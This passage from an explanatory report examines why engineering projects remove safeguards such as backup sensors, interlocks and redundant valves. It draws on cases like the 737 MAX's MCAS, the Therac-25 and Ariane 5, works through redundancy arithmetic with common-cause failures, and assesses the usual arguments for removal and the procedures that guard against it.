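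The software dealt with a handling problem that engineers found in 2012. In a steep banked spiral, a certification maneuver, the MAX's nose tended to pitch up and the control column could suddenly feel slack. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not help enough, so it turned to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilts the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down.

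*The inside story of MCAS*, a Seattle Times investigation syndicated on InsuranceNewsNet, reports that the original MCAS acted only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a high G-force (strong vertical acceleration). It could then move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees.

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing's program leaders approved a wider role for MCAS on March 30 of that year, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The stabilizer has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so engineers raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees. Slow flight does not produce high G-forces, so they also had to remove the acceleration condition, which meant that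 a single angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS.

Every MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the versions of MCAS before the crashes read only one of them at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. None of the accounts cited here describes an earlier MAX design that compared the two. The Seattle Times wrote that the original design needed "two distinct sensors", but it meant one for angle and one for acceleration. A shortened New York Times investigation in the NZ Herald mentions "multiple sensors measuring the plane's acceleration and its angle to the wind", which is easy to misread as meaning more than one angle sensor.

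Boeing had used at least two angle sensors for MCAS on the KC-46, a military tanker based on the 767. The tanker's MCAS also moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had less power, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. Because the MAX was not a successor to the tanker, it is more accurate to say that Boeing never fitted the second sensor to the MAX's MCAS than that it failed to carry the tanker's safeguards over.

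People who worked on the aircraft disagree about whether the acceleration condition was a safeguard. One told the Seattle Times that "the trigger isn't a safeguard", because it only determines when the system operates. Three others told the New York Times that MCAS had two thresholds to make sure it didn't misfire. Whatever its purpose, the condition worked as a safeguard, because passenger flights almost never reach the G-forces it required. A broken angle sensor would therefore hardly ever have set off the original MCAS during an ordinary climb.

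Boeing dropped the condition because MCAS could not do its new job otherwise, not to save weight, money or time, so this is not a late removal in the strict sense. Boeing's mistake was to put nothing in its place, although the aircraft already carried a second angle sensor and using it would have added no weight.

Boeing's hazard ratings help explain why MCAS did not use the second sensor. The company rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it must happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. The rules usually allow a system with that rating to depend on a single sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation during the extreme maneuver as "hazardous", which usually calls for more than one sensor, but the rules make an exception for situations that aircraft are unlikely to meet.

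The "major" rating depended on pilots stopping the unwanted movement within three or four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this in its internal documents for years without telling the FAA. The stabilizer moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full 2.5-degree activation would have finished in about nine seconds, before a pilot that slow stopped it. Two full activations could move the stabilizer to its nose-down limit, about 4.7 degrees from level flight. Boeing apparently did not consider in its failure analysis that MCAS could activate repeatedly.

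The sensors were not very dependable either. They stick out from the fuselage, where birds and ground equipment can hit them. The NZ Herald's version of the New York Times investigation notes that Boeing's failure probability left out this kind of damage. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or having to be repaired, replaced or adjusted.

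Requiring two sensors to agree would have been much better than relying on one, because it makes MCAS far less likely to misfire and pilots would rarely need the system. The argument for a single sensor was that, with two, MCAS would stop working whenever either failed. It might then be missing when a pilot needed it, or the airline might have to take the aircraft out of service. Suppose each sensor gives a falsely high reading on 1 flight in 100,000. MCAS would misfire that often with one sensor. With two that must agree, it would misfire on 1 flight in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but would be unavailable on 1 in 50,000.

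Cost and schedule pressure affected how Boeing presented MCAS. The company wanted pilots of the older 737 to fly the MAX without simulator training. In June 2013, an employee wrote that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system.

On the day in 2016 that Boeing's leaders approved the stronger MCAS, the chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the flight crew's manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot knew. This is good evidence that Boeing tried to avoid extra scrutiny and training. It is less direct evidence about the choice of a single sensor, because the people who made that choice had the hazard rating to rely on.

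In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and a colleague answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. A week later, participants in a review meeting concluded that the system did not need a redesign. In both crashes, MCAS kept running on the false readings.

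Boeing had also considered a warning light for MCAS in 2012, but assigned its function to the existing speed trim light. The MCAS light would have come on when the system failed to activate, so it would not have warned pilots of a false activation, but they would at least have known from it that MCAS existed.

Boeing said that it had told the FAA about the wider role of MCAS many times, that FAA staff had watched it work during test flights, and that the final design met all the rules. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash gave the last claim some support, as it found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no violations. An international panel, however, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it properly, and that Boeing employees who did certification work had faced "undue pressures", according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*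 (2019).

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the FAA also identified the single sensor as a safety issue, listing it first in the August 2020 summary of its own review of the MAX.

Boeing's fix used the second angle sensor and limited MCAS to one activation. If the sensors disagree substantially, MCAS does not act, according to the Seattle Times' *Boeing 737 MAX had lack of redundancies* (2019). Some observers wanted a third sensor, which Airbus aircraft typically have, because a computer with only two cannot always tell which is wrong. Boeing also redesigned the software so that the two flight computers constantly check each other, AVweb reported in *Boeing Redesigning Max Control System*.

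### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

The machine could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable first had to move the target and a filter into the beam's path, or the full beam would hit the patient.

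The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam if the machine is not set up safely. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left much of this work to software in the Therac-25. According to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), the new machine had no hardware interlocks or supervisory circuits to keep a software error from becoming a catastrophe.

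In 1986, two patients at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, received fatal overdoses. Each time, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the setting to electrons. The software missed part of the correction, so the machine fired the strong beam meant for X-rays without the target in place.

*The Therac-25 Incidents* notes that the Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25, but also had interlocks that limited the consequences. Only the Therac-25, which lacked those interlocks, killed people. This comparison is unusually good evidence, because with most missing safeguards we have to guess what would have happened if the designers had kept them.

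The interlocks had also hidden the error. Nobody could tell from the Therac-20's good record whether the software or the hardware was keeping patients safe. Fixing that error would not have prevented every overdose, because one in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987 came from a different error. An interlock that checks the turntable's position can stop the beam whichever error misplaced it.

We know less about why the manufacturer left the interlocks out. No official investigation took place, so Leveson's *Medical Devices* is based on partial information about the machine's development and management. Leveson and Turner thought that companies in general were either deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense or trusting software too much. Either could be true here, but no surviving record shows that cost was the reason. The manufacturer left the interlocks out while designing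 a new model, when keeping them would have been relatively cheap, and added hardware protection after the accidents.

Thirty years later, software often controlled the hardware backups that engineers still used, as Leveson observed in *The Therac-25*. A faulty program can then disable both the main system and its backup.

The Therac-25 accidents were unusual because they involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner pointed out that in most computer-related accidents, the software does what its specification asks, but the specification leaves something out or mishandles an unusual condition. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost this way.

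### Ariane 5 and the limit on computing capacity

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on June 4, 1996, carrying four research satellites and no people. About 40 seconds into the flight, it swerved, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement.

The system's computer was meant to use no more than 80 percent of its capacity. Its software converted some numbers from a larger format to a smaller one that cannot hold anything above 32,767. A number above that limit caused an error. Programmers could protect a conversion by adding code to handle oversized numbers, but this used some of the computer's capacity.

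Engineers found seven variables that could cause this error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep their values small enough. One of the three, called horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed.

Computing capacity had a fixed limit here, as weight does in an aircraft. Each protection used some of that capacity, so the engineers kept the ones they thought most valuable. Orion's designers later did much the same with backups. But the 80 percent target left a fifth of the computer's capacity in reserve. The inquiry board did not report how much of that reserve three more protections would have used, so we can't tell whether the limit forced the engineers to leave them out.

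The reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, an earlier rocket with practically the same system, because its horizontal bias could not reach the limit early in the flight. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster. The project's partners had agreed not to include Ariane 5's flight path in the system's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had used flight path data to check the unprotected variables. The justification was also missing from the source code, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice the assumption.

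About 37 seconds after the main engine ignition command, the failure unfolded as follows:

1. The horizontal bias grew too large to convert, and the backup unit's computer shut down.
2. A fraction of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
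5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, and the forces tore it apart.

The two units had a common-cause failure. They had the same hardware and software, so the backup could cover a broken part but not a bad program. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary, calls the failures simultaneous, but the backup failed first, which left nothing to switch to. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error because it was written for random hardware faults, where switching to a healthy backup makes sense.

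The calculation that failed had no use by then. It helped align the system before launch, and on Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. Switching the function off at lift-off would have saved the rocket without using any more computing capacity.

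The project also cut a test that could have revealed the problem. It had originally planned to connect the real inertial reference units to a full simulation of the flight and feed them artificial sensor signals. In 1992, it decided to represent the units with software models instead. The recorded reasons were technical:

- The units had already passed their own qualification tests.
- The artificial signals would not be precise enough to test navigation.
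- Engineers could simulate equipment failures only with a model.
- The units and the simulator ran at different speeds, which made them harder to connect.

The inquiry board accepted these points as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. It believed a full simulation was meant to check that everything worked together on this particular rocket, and that this was worth some loss of precision. Cost and schedule were not among the stated reasons, so we should not assume that the project was trying to save money or time. After the accident, engineers ran the system's software in a simulation with the actual flight path, and it failed just as it had on the rocket.

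## Which arguments are used to defend a removal, and do they hold?

People who want to remove a safeguard tend to use the same few arguments. Each of the seven below is sometimes right, depending on a fact about the product that somebody could check before removing it.

| Argument | It holds if | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The main part is reliable enough | Its failures add little to the product's total risk | Failure records for the same part in the same job |
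| Another layer covers the hazard | No likely event disables both layers | The remaining layer's performance with the main part switched off |
| The operator will cope | Ordinary operators notice the failure, understand it and act in time | Timed trials without advance warning |
| An extra part adds complexity and new failures | The part causes more harm than it prevents | An estimate of both kinds of failure |
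| The weight or delay itself costs safety or the mission | The saving is worth more than the added risk | Both sides of the trade in the same units |
| It has never been needed | The record is long enough and covers hard conditions | The number of uses, and whether anyone recorded activations |
| It can be put back later | Space, connections, weight and money stay reserved for it | A retrofit design with a price and a deadline |

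Several of these arguments depend on how much a backup adds in the first place, which is often less than a simple calculation suggests.

### What a second valve adds

Anderson, Stott and colleagues work through a small example in *Factors which Limit the Value of Additional Redundancy*. They were NASA and contractor engineers on Ares I, the rocket that was to launch Orion, and they wanted more freedom to use fewer backups, so they had no reason to exaggerate the value of redundancy.

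Suppose a valve opens on command 95 percent of the time, and the vehicle is lost if the valve stays shut. Engineers add a second valve in parallel, so fluid flows if either one opens. If the valves fail independently, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, so the pair works 99.75 percent of the time. In general, if each part fails with probability q, n independent parts all fail with probability qⁿ.

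Identical valves can also have common-cause failures, however, for example from a factory defect or vibration. The beta factor, β, is the share of a part's failures that have a common cause. The chance that both valves fail is then:

**βq + [(1 − β)q]²**

The first term covers failures of both valves from a common cause, and the second covers two separate failures that coincide. Anderson and colleagues used a beta factor of 3.09 percent, a generic figure from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. With q = 0.05, the two terms are about 0.0015 and 0.0023, so the pair works 99.61 percent of the time. The second valve cuts failures from 5 percent to 0.39 percent, or about thirteenfold, compared with twentyfold if the valves were independent.

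The gap is much larger for a better valve. If one valve fails once in 1,000 uses, two independent valves would both fail once in a million, a 1,000-fold improvement. With the same beta factor, both fail about once in 31,000 uses, which is only about a 31-fold improvement. Common causes account for 97 percent of those failures. The gain from a second valve can't exceed 1/β, or about 32-fold, however reliable the valves are.

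| One valve fails | Gain from one backup, if independent | Gain from one backup, with common causes | Gain from two backups, with common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 uses | 20-fold | 13-fold | 30-fold |
| 1 in 1,000 uses | 1,000-fold | 31-fold | 32-fold |

For the better valve, a second backup adds almost nothing. The model slightly understates the benefit, because it assumes that a common cause always disables every valve, but the result supports the decision by Orion's engineers to give up second backups. It doesn't support removing an only backup, which would make failures 31 times as frequent.

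Rules of thumb can also undervalue a backup. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) reports that some program managers believe a second component halves the chance of failure. Applied to the valves above, this rule would overestimate the chance of failure with a backup by a factor of 6 for the poor valve and 15 for the good one.

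### The main part is reliable enough

This argument is most convincing when the rest of the product is much more likely to fail. NASA assumed that Ares I could lose no more than 1 mission in 500. Suppose everything except the flight electronics fails at that rate, and the electronics fail on 1 flight in 20,000. The total risk is about 0.205 percent. Making the electronics ten times more reliable would reduce it to about 0.2005 percent, a difference nobody would notice, so the weight would be more useful elsewhere.

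The removal of one of Ares I's sets of flight electronics was well supported. The vehicle originally had four parallel sets and could tolerate two failures. A safety board approved a change to three sets, which could still tolerate one failure, after studies showed that the fourth added limited benefit because a common cause could disable several sets at once. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the new design would lose 1 mission in 7,200 if 10 percent of failures had a common cause, and 1 in 15,000 at the shuttle's figure of 2.5 percent. Meeting the original goal of 1 in 20,000 would have required reducing common-cause failures to about 1 percent, which they thought might be unattainable. Even at 1 in 7,200, the electronics would have added only about 7 percent to a risk of 1 in 500.

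The argument gets weaker each time a project reuses it, as with the fasteners on the Boeing 787, so whoever approves an exemption needs a running total of the exemptions already granted.

The other difficulty is measuring very high reliability. The FAA expects a safety-critical element of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours, according to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how regulators use redundancy. Showing this directly with 95 percent confidence would take 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, about 750 years without a failure. Engineers usually reach such figures by multiplying the failure rates of redundant parts, so if they remove the backup, they also lose the calculation that supported the figure.

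Downer found that in practice the FAA relies more on the records of earlier aircraft and requires new designs to resemble them closely. Those records are good evidence if the part does the same job in the same conditions. Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had a good record on a slower rocket.

### Another layer covers the hazard

A second layer is most dependable if it works differently from the first. For example, aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation, and a blocked pressure port doesn't affect the radar. But there is no clear point at which two layers are different or separate enough. American and European regulators disagreed about what an identically worded rule on separating redundant wiring required in the Boeing 747-400, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in certification.

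Layers that look separate on a diagram can share a location, a power supply or a mechanic. Downer gives several aviation examples:

- In June 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean. They restarted after the aircraft had glided down out of the ash cloud.
- In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps and its own fluid, but the same shrapnel could reach them all.
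- On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks.

Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

Reviews can also share a weakness. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that each reviewer was less careful because so many others were checking. This is a guess about Genesis, but it is a good reason not to treat three reviewers' approvals as three independent safeguards.

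To test the argument, engineers can list events that could disable both layers, then switch off the main layer and see whether the other one catches the hazard. They should also ask whether another team is counting on the layer they want to remove, which the F-22's two design teams apparently did not do.

### The operator will cope

People can improvise in ways that a spare part can't. After the DC-10 lost its hydraulics, the crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines, and some of those on board survived the landing. One NASA engineer described the astronaut in a space capsule as "a redundant component".

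A design that counts on an operator as a backup should assign the operator a failure rate, as it would for any other backup. Suppose an operator notices 95 percent of failures, correctly identifies 95 percent of those, and acts in time on 95 percent of the ones identified. The operator then handles about 86 percent of failures, which cuts the failure rate about sevenfold. That reduction is useful, but only about half of what the second valve provides in the poorer pair.

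A failure can also make the operator perform worse. At Kegworth in England in 1989, the crew of a British Midland 737 had trouble with one engine and shut down the other, which was working. Monitoring a system that almost never fails is boring and gives people little practice at handling failures. Before 1982, the aviation industry considered the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

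Downer gives another reason the argument appeals to manufacturers. The FAA assesses the crew separately from the aircraft, so if a designer gives a task to the pilot, the aircraft's reliability figures exclude the pilot's possible mistakes. The figures may then improve even if the aircraft is no safer.

Surprising ordinary operators with the failure in a simulator and timing them would show whether they can respond fast enough. They should be tired, busy or wearing winter gloves if real operators might be. In one such test for the 737 MAX, a test pilot reacted slowly, but Boeing kept its more optimistic assumption about how fast pilots would react.

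### An extra part adds complexity and new failures

Anderson and colleagues extend their valve example to show how this happens. A valve can also fail by opening when it should stay shut. Two valves side by side make this more likely, because either one can let fluid through. If both kinds of failure could be catastrophic, NASA's usual rules called for protection against each, so the engineers add a valve in line with each of the first two.

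In the four-valve arrangement, fluid flows only if both valves on the same branch open. The arrangement opens on command 99.05 percent of the time, or 98.95 percent when common-cause failures are included. It weighs four times as much as a single valve and fails to open about one-fifth as often. Two valves in parallel fail to open one-thirteenth as often as a single valve.

Those figures leave out what the extra valves are for, however. Suppose each valve also opens by mistake 1 percent of the time, and all failures are independent:

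| Arrangement | Fails to open | Opens by mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valve | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Two side by side | 0.25% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Four | 0.95% | 0.02% | 0.97% |

With these invented leak rates, four valves are still the safest choice. If an accidental opening were harmless, two would be better. So engineers need to know how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does before they can say a part adds more risk than it removes.

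The early design for the International Space Station had a similar problem. A central supply was to send carbon dioxide to each rack of powered equipment to put out fires. Each rack needed two valves so that the gas would arrive even if one stuck shut. Carbon dioxide released by accident could suffocate the crew, and guarding against that as well brought the total to four valves per rack. NASA rejected the system because of its cost and complexity, and instead gave each rack a port for a portable fire extinguisher.

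The simpler system depends on an astronaut reaching the rack, and Anderson and colleagues doubt it was clearly the best answer. The example is better evidence that rigid rules can make a safeguard unaffordable than that the crew was safer without automatic fire suppression.

Their other example comes from Ares I, where eight small valves controlled the main valves that fed hydrogen and oxygen to the upper-stage engine. Someone proposed replacing the eight with a single valve to save weight and money. NASA compared both designs with two compromises and found that the single valve was less likely to fail overall than the set of eight, although one failure would be enough to lose the function. The most reliable design was a compromise that protected against some single failures but not all. The other compromise was the least reliable, so the number of parts did not predict reliability.

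An added safety part can also damage the rest of the product. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*).

Downer uses a hypothetical aircraft to show when this kind of damage outweighs the benefit. Each engine fails on 1 flight in 10, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on one engine, and the engines fail independently. With one engine, the aircraft would be lost on 10 percent of flights. With two, it would be lost on 2.8 percent, either because an engine explodes or because both stop. With four, the loss rate rises to 3.9 percent because more engines could explode. If only 1 in 100 engine failures were explosive, four engines would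 be safer than two.

Anyone making the complexity argument should therefore name the new failure and estimate how often it will happen. Even if they are right, removal may not be the best remedy, because engineers could shield the extra part, simplify it, or move it away from anything it could damage.

### The weight or delay itself costs safety or the mission

A safeguard can use up resources that would prevent more harm elsewhere. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US regulators ordered nuclear power plants to increase security. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that interviews with guards suggested some plants responded with longer shifts, quicker background checks and less training. Putting more guards on duty could therefore have made the guards at a plant less effective on average.

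On Ares I, the first stage and the engine came from older designs, so engineers looked for weight savings mainly in the new upper stage. Each backup they kept there reduced what the rocket could lift and needed power and cooling. The argument for removing a backup to save weight is persuasive if engineers can say where the saved weight will go. If the saving is only counted in the rocket's total weight, nobody can compare the risk of removing the backup with the risk of keeping it.

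When someone defends a removal as worth the money, the claim reduces to a short formula. The removal pays if:

**S > Δp × L**

A removal breaks even when Δp = S/L. Here S is the value of everything the removal saves over the product's life, Δp is the increase in the probability of a serious loss over that period, and L is the cost of that loss, including whatever value the project puts on lives.

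A hypothetical uncrewed cargo aircraft has a backup fuel pump. Leaving out the backup frees payload capacity worth $60,000 and saves $40,000 in purchase and maintenance, so S is $100,000. A crash costs $20 million, so the removal breaks even if it raises the chance of losing the aircraft over its life by 0.5 percentage points. The aircraft will make 10,000 flights, and the backup would prevent about 97 percent of losses from pump failure, as with the better valves.

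If the main pump fails once in 100,000 flights, removing the backup adds about 9 percentage points to the lifetime risk, and the expected loss is $1.8 million. If it fails once in 10 million flights, the expected loss is about $19,000. The break-even failure rate is about once in 2 million flights. The result depends far more on the failure rate than on the price of the pump or the value of the payload, and the failure rate is the hardest number to find out.

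The formula also adds gains and losses that may fall to different people. A manufacturer keeps the $100,000, while the customer or the people under the flight path may bear most of the loss. Engineers can estimate Δp, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk other people should accept.

A delay can be treated in the same way, and it may do great harm if the product itself saves lives. But that harm ends when the product arrives, so a fair comparison has to weigh it against the added risk over all the years people use the product without the safeguard.

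### It has never been needed

A long record without trouble is real evidence, and it can be very good evidence for a part that has run millions of times. The usual mistake is to infer too much from a short record, as NASA's managers did after 24 shuttle flights.

Suppose the main part has worked 100 times in a row. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5 percent when p is about 3 percent. If the true rate were higher, a clean run of 100 would happen less than one time in twenty. We can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that the part fails at most about 3 percent of the time. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3/n.

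If twenty pilots all cope with an emergency in a simulator, pilots in general might still fail up to 14 percent of the time. The owner of the cargo aircraft would need about 6 million flights without a pump failure, the entire working lives of 600 aircraft, to be confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 2 million.

Engineers can sometimes learn more by combining the record of successes with other evidence, such as bench tests that run the main part until it breaks or measurements of how fast it wears. Unlike a count of successes, these can show how close the part has come to failing.

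The trials also have to include hard conditions. Before 1982, the 747's record contained no flights through dense volcanic ash, so it couldn't show what ash would do. With enough exposure, even very unlikely events happen. Norman recalls a pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing, because the chance was one in a million. At some 7 million flights a year, an event with that chance per flight happens about seven times a year.

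A safeguard that was "never needed" may have done its job without anybody noticing, like the Therac-20's interlocks, which concealed a software error. A backup can also fail while it sits idle. In 1995, the FAA criticized the 737's rudder control because its reserve part did so little that it could break without anyone finding out. The useful records show how often the safeguard activated and how often somebody tested it. Without them, the lack of trouble shows only that the whole system has survived so far.

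### It can be put back later

Arguing that the part can be added later is reasonable if the product is designed to allow it. Navies describe some ships as "fitted for but not with" a piece of equipment, meaning that the ship has the space and connections for it but doesn't carry it. An aircraft could likewise keep the mounting, the wiring and a spare weight allowance for a missing pump. The owner could then install the pump if the risk turned out to be greater than expected, which makes the removal closer to a postponement.

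Without such provision, other teams use up the empty space and the weight reserve, and supplier contracts end. The F-22 did not get an automatic oxygen backup again for about two decades.

The product also carries extra risk until the component is restored. If the cargo aircraft's pump fails at a constant rate and the owner restores the backup after 2,000 of its 10,000 flights, the aircraft has already run about a fifth of the extra risk. If the owner waits for an accident before restoring the backup, it will be too late to prevent that accident.

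A project can show that it intends to restore a removed safety component by reserving the weight in its official weight report, pricing the retrofit, and agreeing in advance on a date or test result that will trigger the retrofit. It should also name someone who can order the work without reopening the argument. A promise to reconsider when there is more margin is much weaker, because the same people will then have to choose between the component and everything else they left out.

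### The dispute over redundancy

The complexity argument draws on a long academic dispute about whether backups make dangerous technology safer. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that they often don't. He thought accidents were inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex, meaning that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Extra warnings and safeguards, he thought, could create new kinds of accidents in such systems by adding complexity. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

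The political scientist Scott Sagan applied similar reasoning to people. After the September 11 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could mean less security, for three reasons:

- **Common-mode error:** each new guard might be working for the attackers, and one insider could defeat the whole force.
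- **Social shirking:** guards may do less if they expect others to do the work.
- **Overcompensation:** people who feel better protected may take more risks.

Bunn accepted that all three could happen but objected that the results depended on invented numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless. Bunn changed the rule so that each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85 percent of its previous level. If the guards' efforts combine like independent backups, the best force in Sagan's version has two guards and is 84 percent effective, while the best in Bunn's has five and is about 92 percent effective. If each additional guard reduces effectiveness by only 5 percent, a larger force becomes almost perfectly effective.

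Bunn also pointed out that a larger guard force might be more willing to fight. Some guards had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. He proposed measuring the effect of adding guards in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already hold, in which both sides use laser-tag-style weapons. The guards know when a test is happening, so the results are imperfect, but they are better evidence than a choice between two invented curves.

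*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Insiders made the extra guards backfire, and shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. But an earlier version of the model held the organization's capacity to supervise guards constant while the force grew, which makes infiltration easier almost by assumption. The simulation therefore shows that hiring guards without adding supervision could be dangerous, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

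Engineers have defended redundancy more broadly. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that an earlier article exaggerated the pitfalls, and distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a shared outside cause. The distinction matters in practice because a shield between two engines may stop fragments but does not protect against volcanic ash. *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* (Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais, 2009) calculates a boundary beyond which another backup is no longer worthwhile. This boundary depends on how common shared failures are, how many backups there already are, and what each one costs. The paper calls blanket criticism of redundancy misguided and argues that engineers would do better to reduce the common causes.

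Dulac and colleagues agreed with Perrow that redundancy can cause accidents, but thought he was too pessimistic because he considered only redundancy as a way to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material, separate parts that might interfere, or simplify the design. On this view, the best reason to remove a safeguard is that the hazard is gone. For example, if the F-35 had cooled its electronics with a liquid that doesn't burn, it would not have needed a valve to keep coolant out of a fire.

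The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Downer, one of the sharper critics, calls redundancy indispensable and mainly objects to the confidence people place in calculations based on it. Paté-Cornell and colleagues, writing about the limitations of redundancy, still found that a redundant part generally reduces the chance of failure. Much of the disagreement is about whether to add another backup to a system that already has some, and an argument against adding one does not automatically justify removing a backup that is already there.

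Overcompensation shows how removing a safety component differs from never adding it. If pilots fly closer to the limits because they trust a backup, adding it may improve safety less than expected. But if a manufacturer later removes the backup without telling them, the pilots may keep flying the same way, and the aircraft could be more dangerous than if it had never had the backup.

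## What has prevented or reversed removals?

Projects have procedures meant to stop teams from removing safeguards too easily, and most large projects also have outside reviewers who can object. It is hard to measure how well these checks work because prevented removals leave little trace. Most of the evidence comes from disputes in which a check failed or nearly failed, and from safeguards that were removed and later restored, such as the Space Shuttle's drag parachute.

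### Procedures that protect a safeguard

Project managers can hold back a weight reserve and release it in stages. Suppose a 1,000 kg spacecraft grows by 430 kg, in line with the average for the ten NASA missions, and gains the last 120 kg after the critical design review. If designers can draw on the whole reserve from the start, they may use it up early and have little except backups left to remove when the last 120 kg is added. Releasing each portion only when its stage begins keeps some of the reserve available for that late growth. A reserve of time can protect late tests in the same way.

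A reserve protects a safeguard only if it is large enough and someone is willing to spend it on the safeguard. The customary 30 percent reserve would have run out on the average mission. Constellation lost its financial reserves before its managers could spend them on the safety work they had planned. In 2013 the F-35A still lacked its two-pound coolant valve, although it had 341 pounds to spare.

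A formal list of safety-critical items makes removal harder by attaching extra rules to each item. The F-22's standby oxygen system was not classified as safety-critical, because other equipment backed it up. That reasoning would be harder to defend under *MIL-STD-1798C*, a US military standard for aircraft mechanical equipment, which requires engineers to classify an emergency system as safety-critical if it keeps a safety-critical function going when the main system fails. A program could still argue that a part provides only ordinary redundancy, which would give it the lower label "mission-critical". The standard also requires that the failure of a redundant part be detectable.

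A safety classification does little if managers can waive the rules that come with it. In 1982, NASA stopped counting on the backup seal in the shuttle's booster joints and reclassified the joints as having no backup. It then kept flying under a waiver until it lost Challenger.

In the Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan For Aircraft Design* (2006), US airlines, manufacturers and regulators tried to have changes to flight-critical components treated as major unless the applicant showed that they were minor. The team also wanted manufacturers to identify parts and procedures that nobody should modify without understanding why the regulator had approved the original. The FAA was going to issue formal guidance on this, but in October 2006 the planners chose a white paper instead. Eight years later, Boeing's engineers approved the removal of the 787's fastener caps with little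 FAA involvement, so the plan did not ensure that regulators would examine such changes closely.

### Checking the whole system again

The F-22 teams needed a fresh analysis of the whole oxygen supply after each deletion, and nobody did one. Some industries require a safety case, a written argument that a complete system is safe enough, and engineers can be made to revise it whenever a layer disappears. (AI developers have borrowed the idea.)

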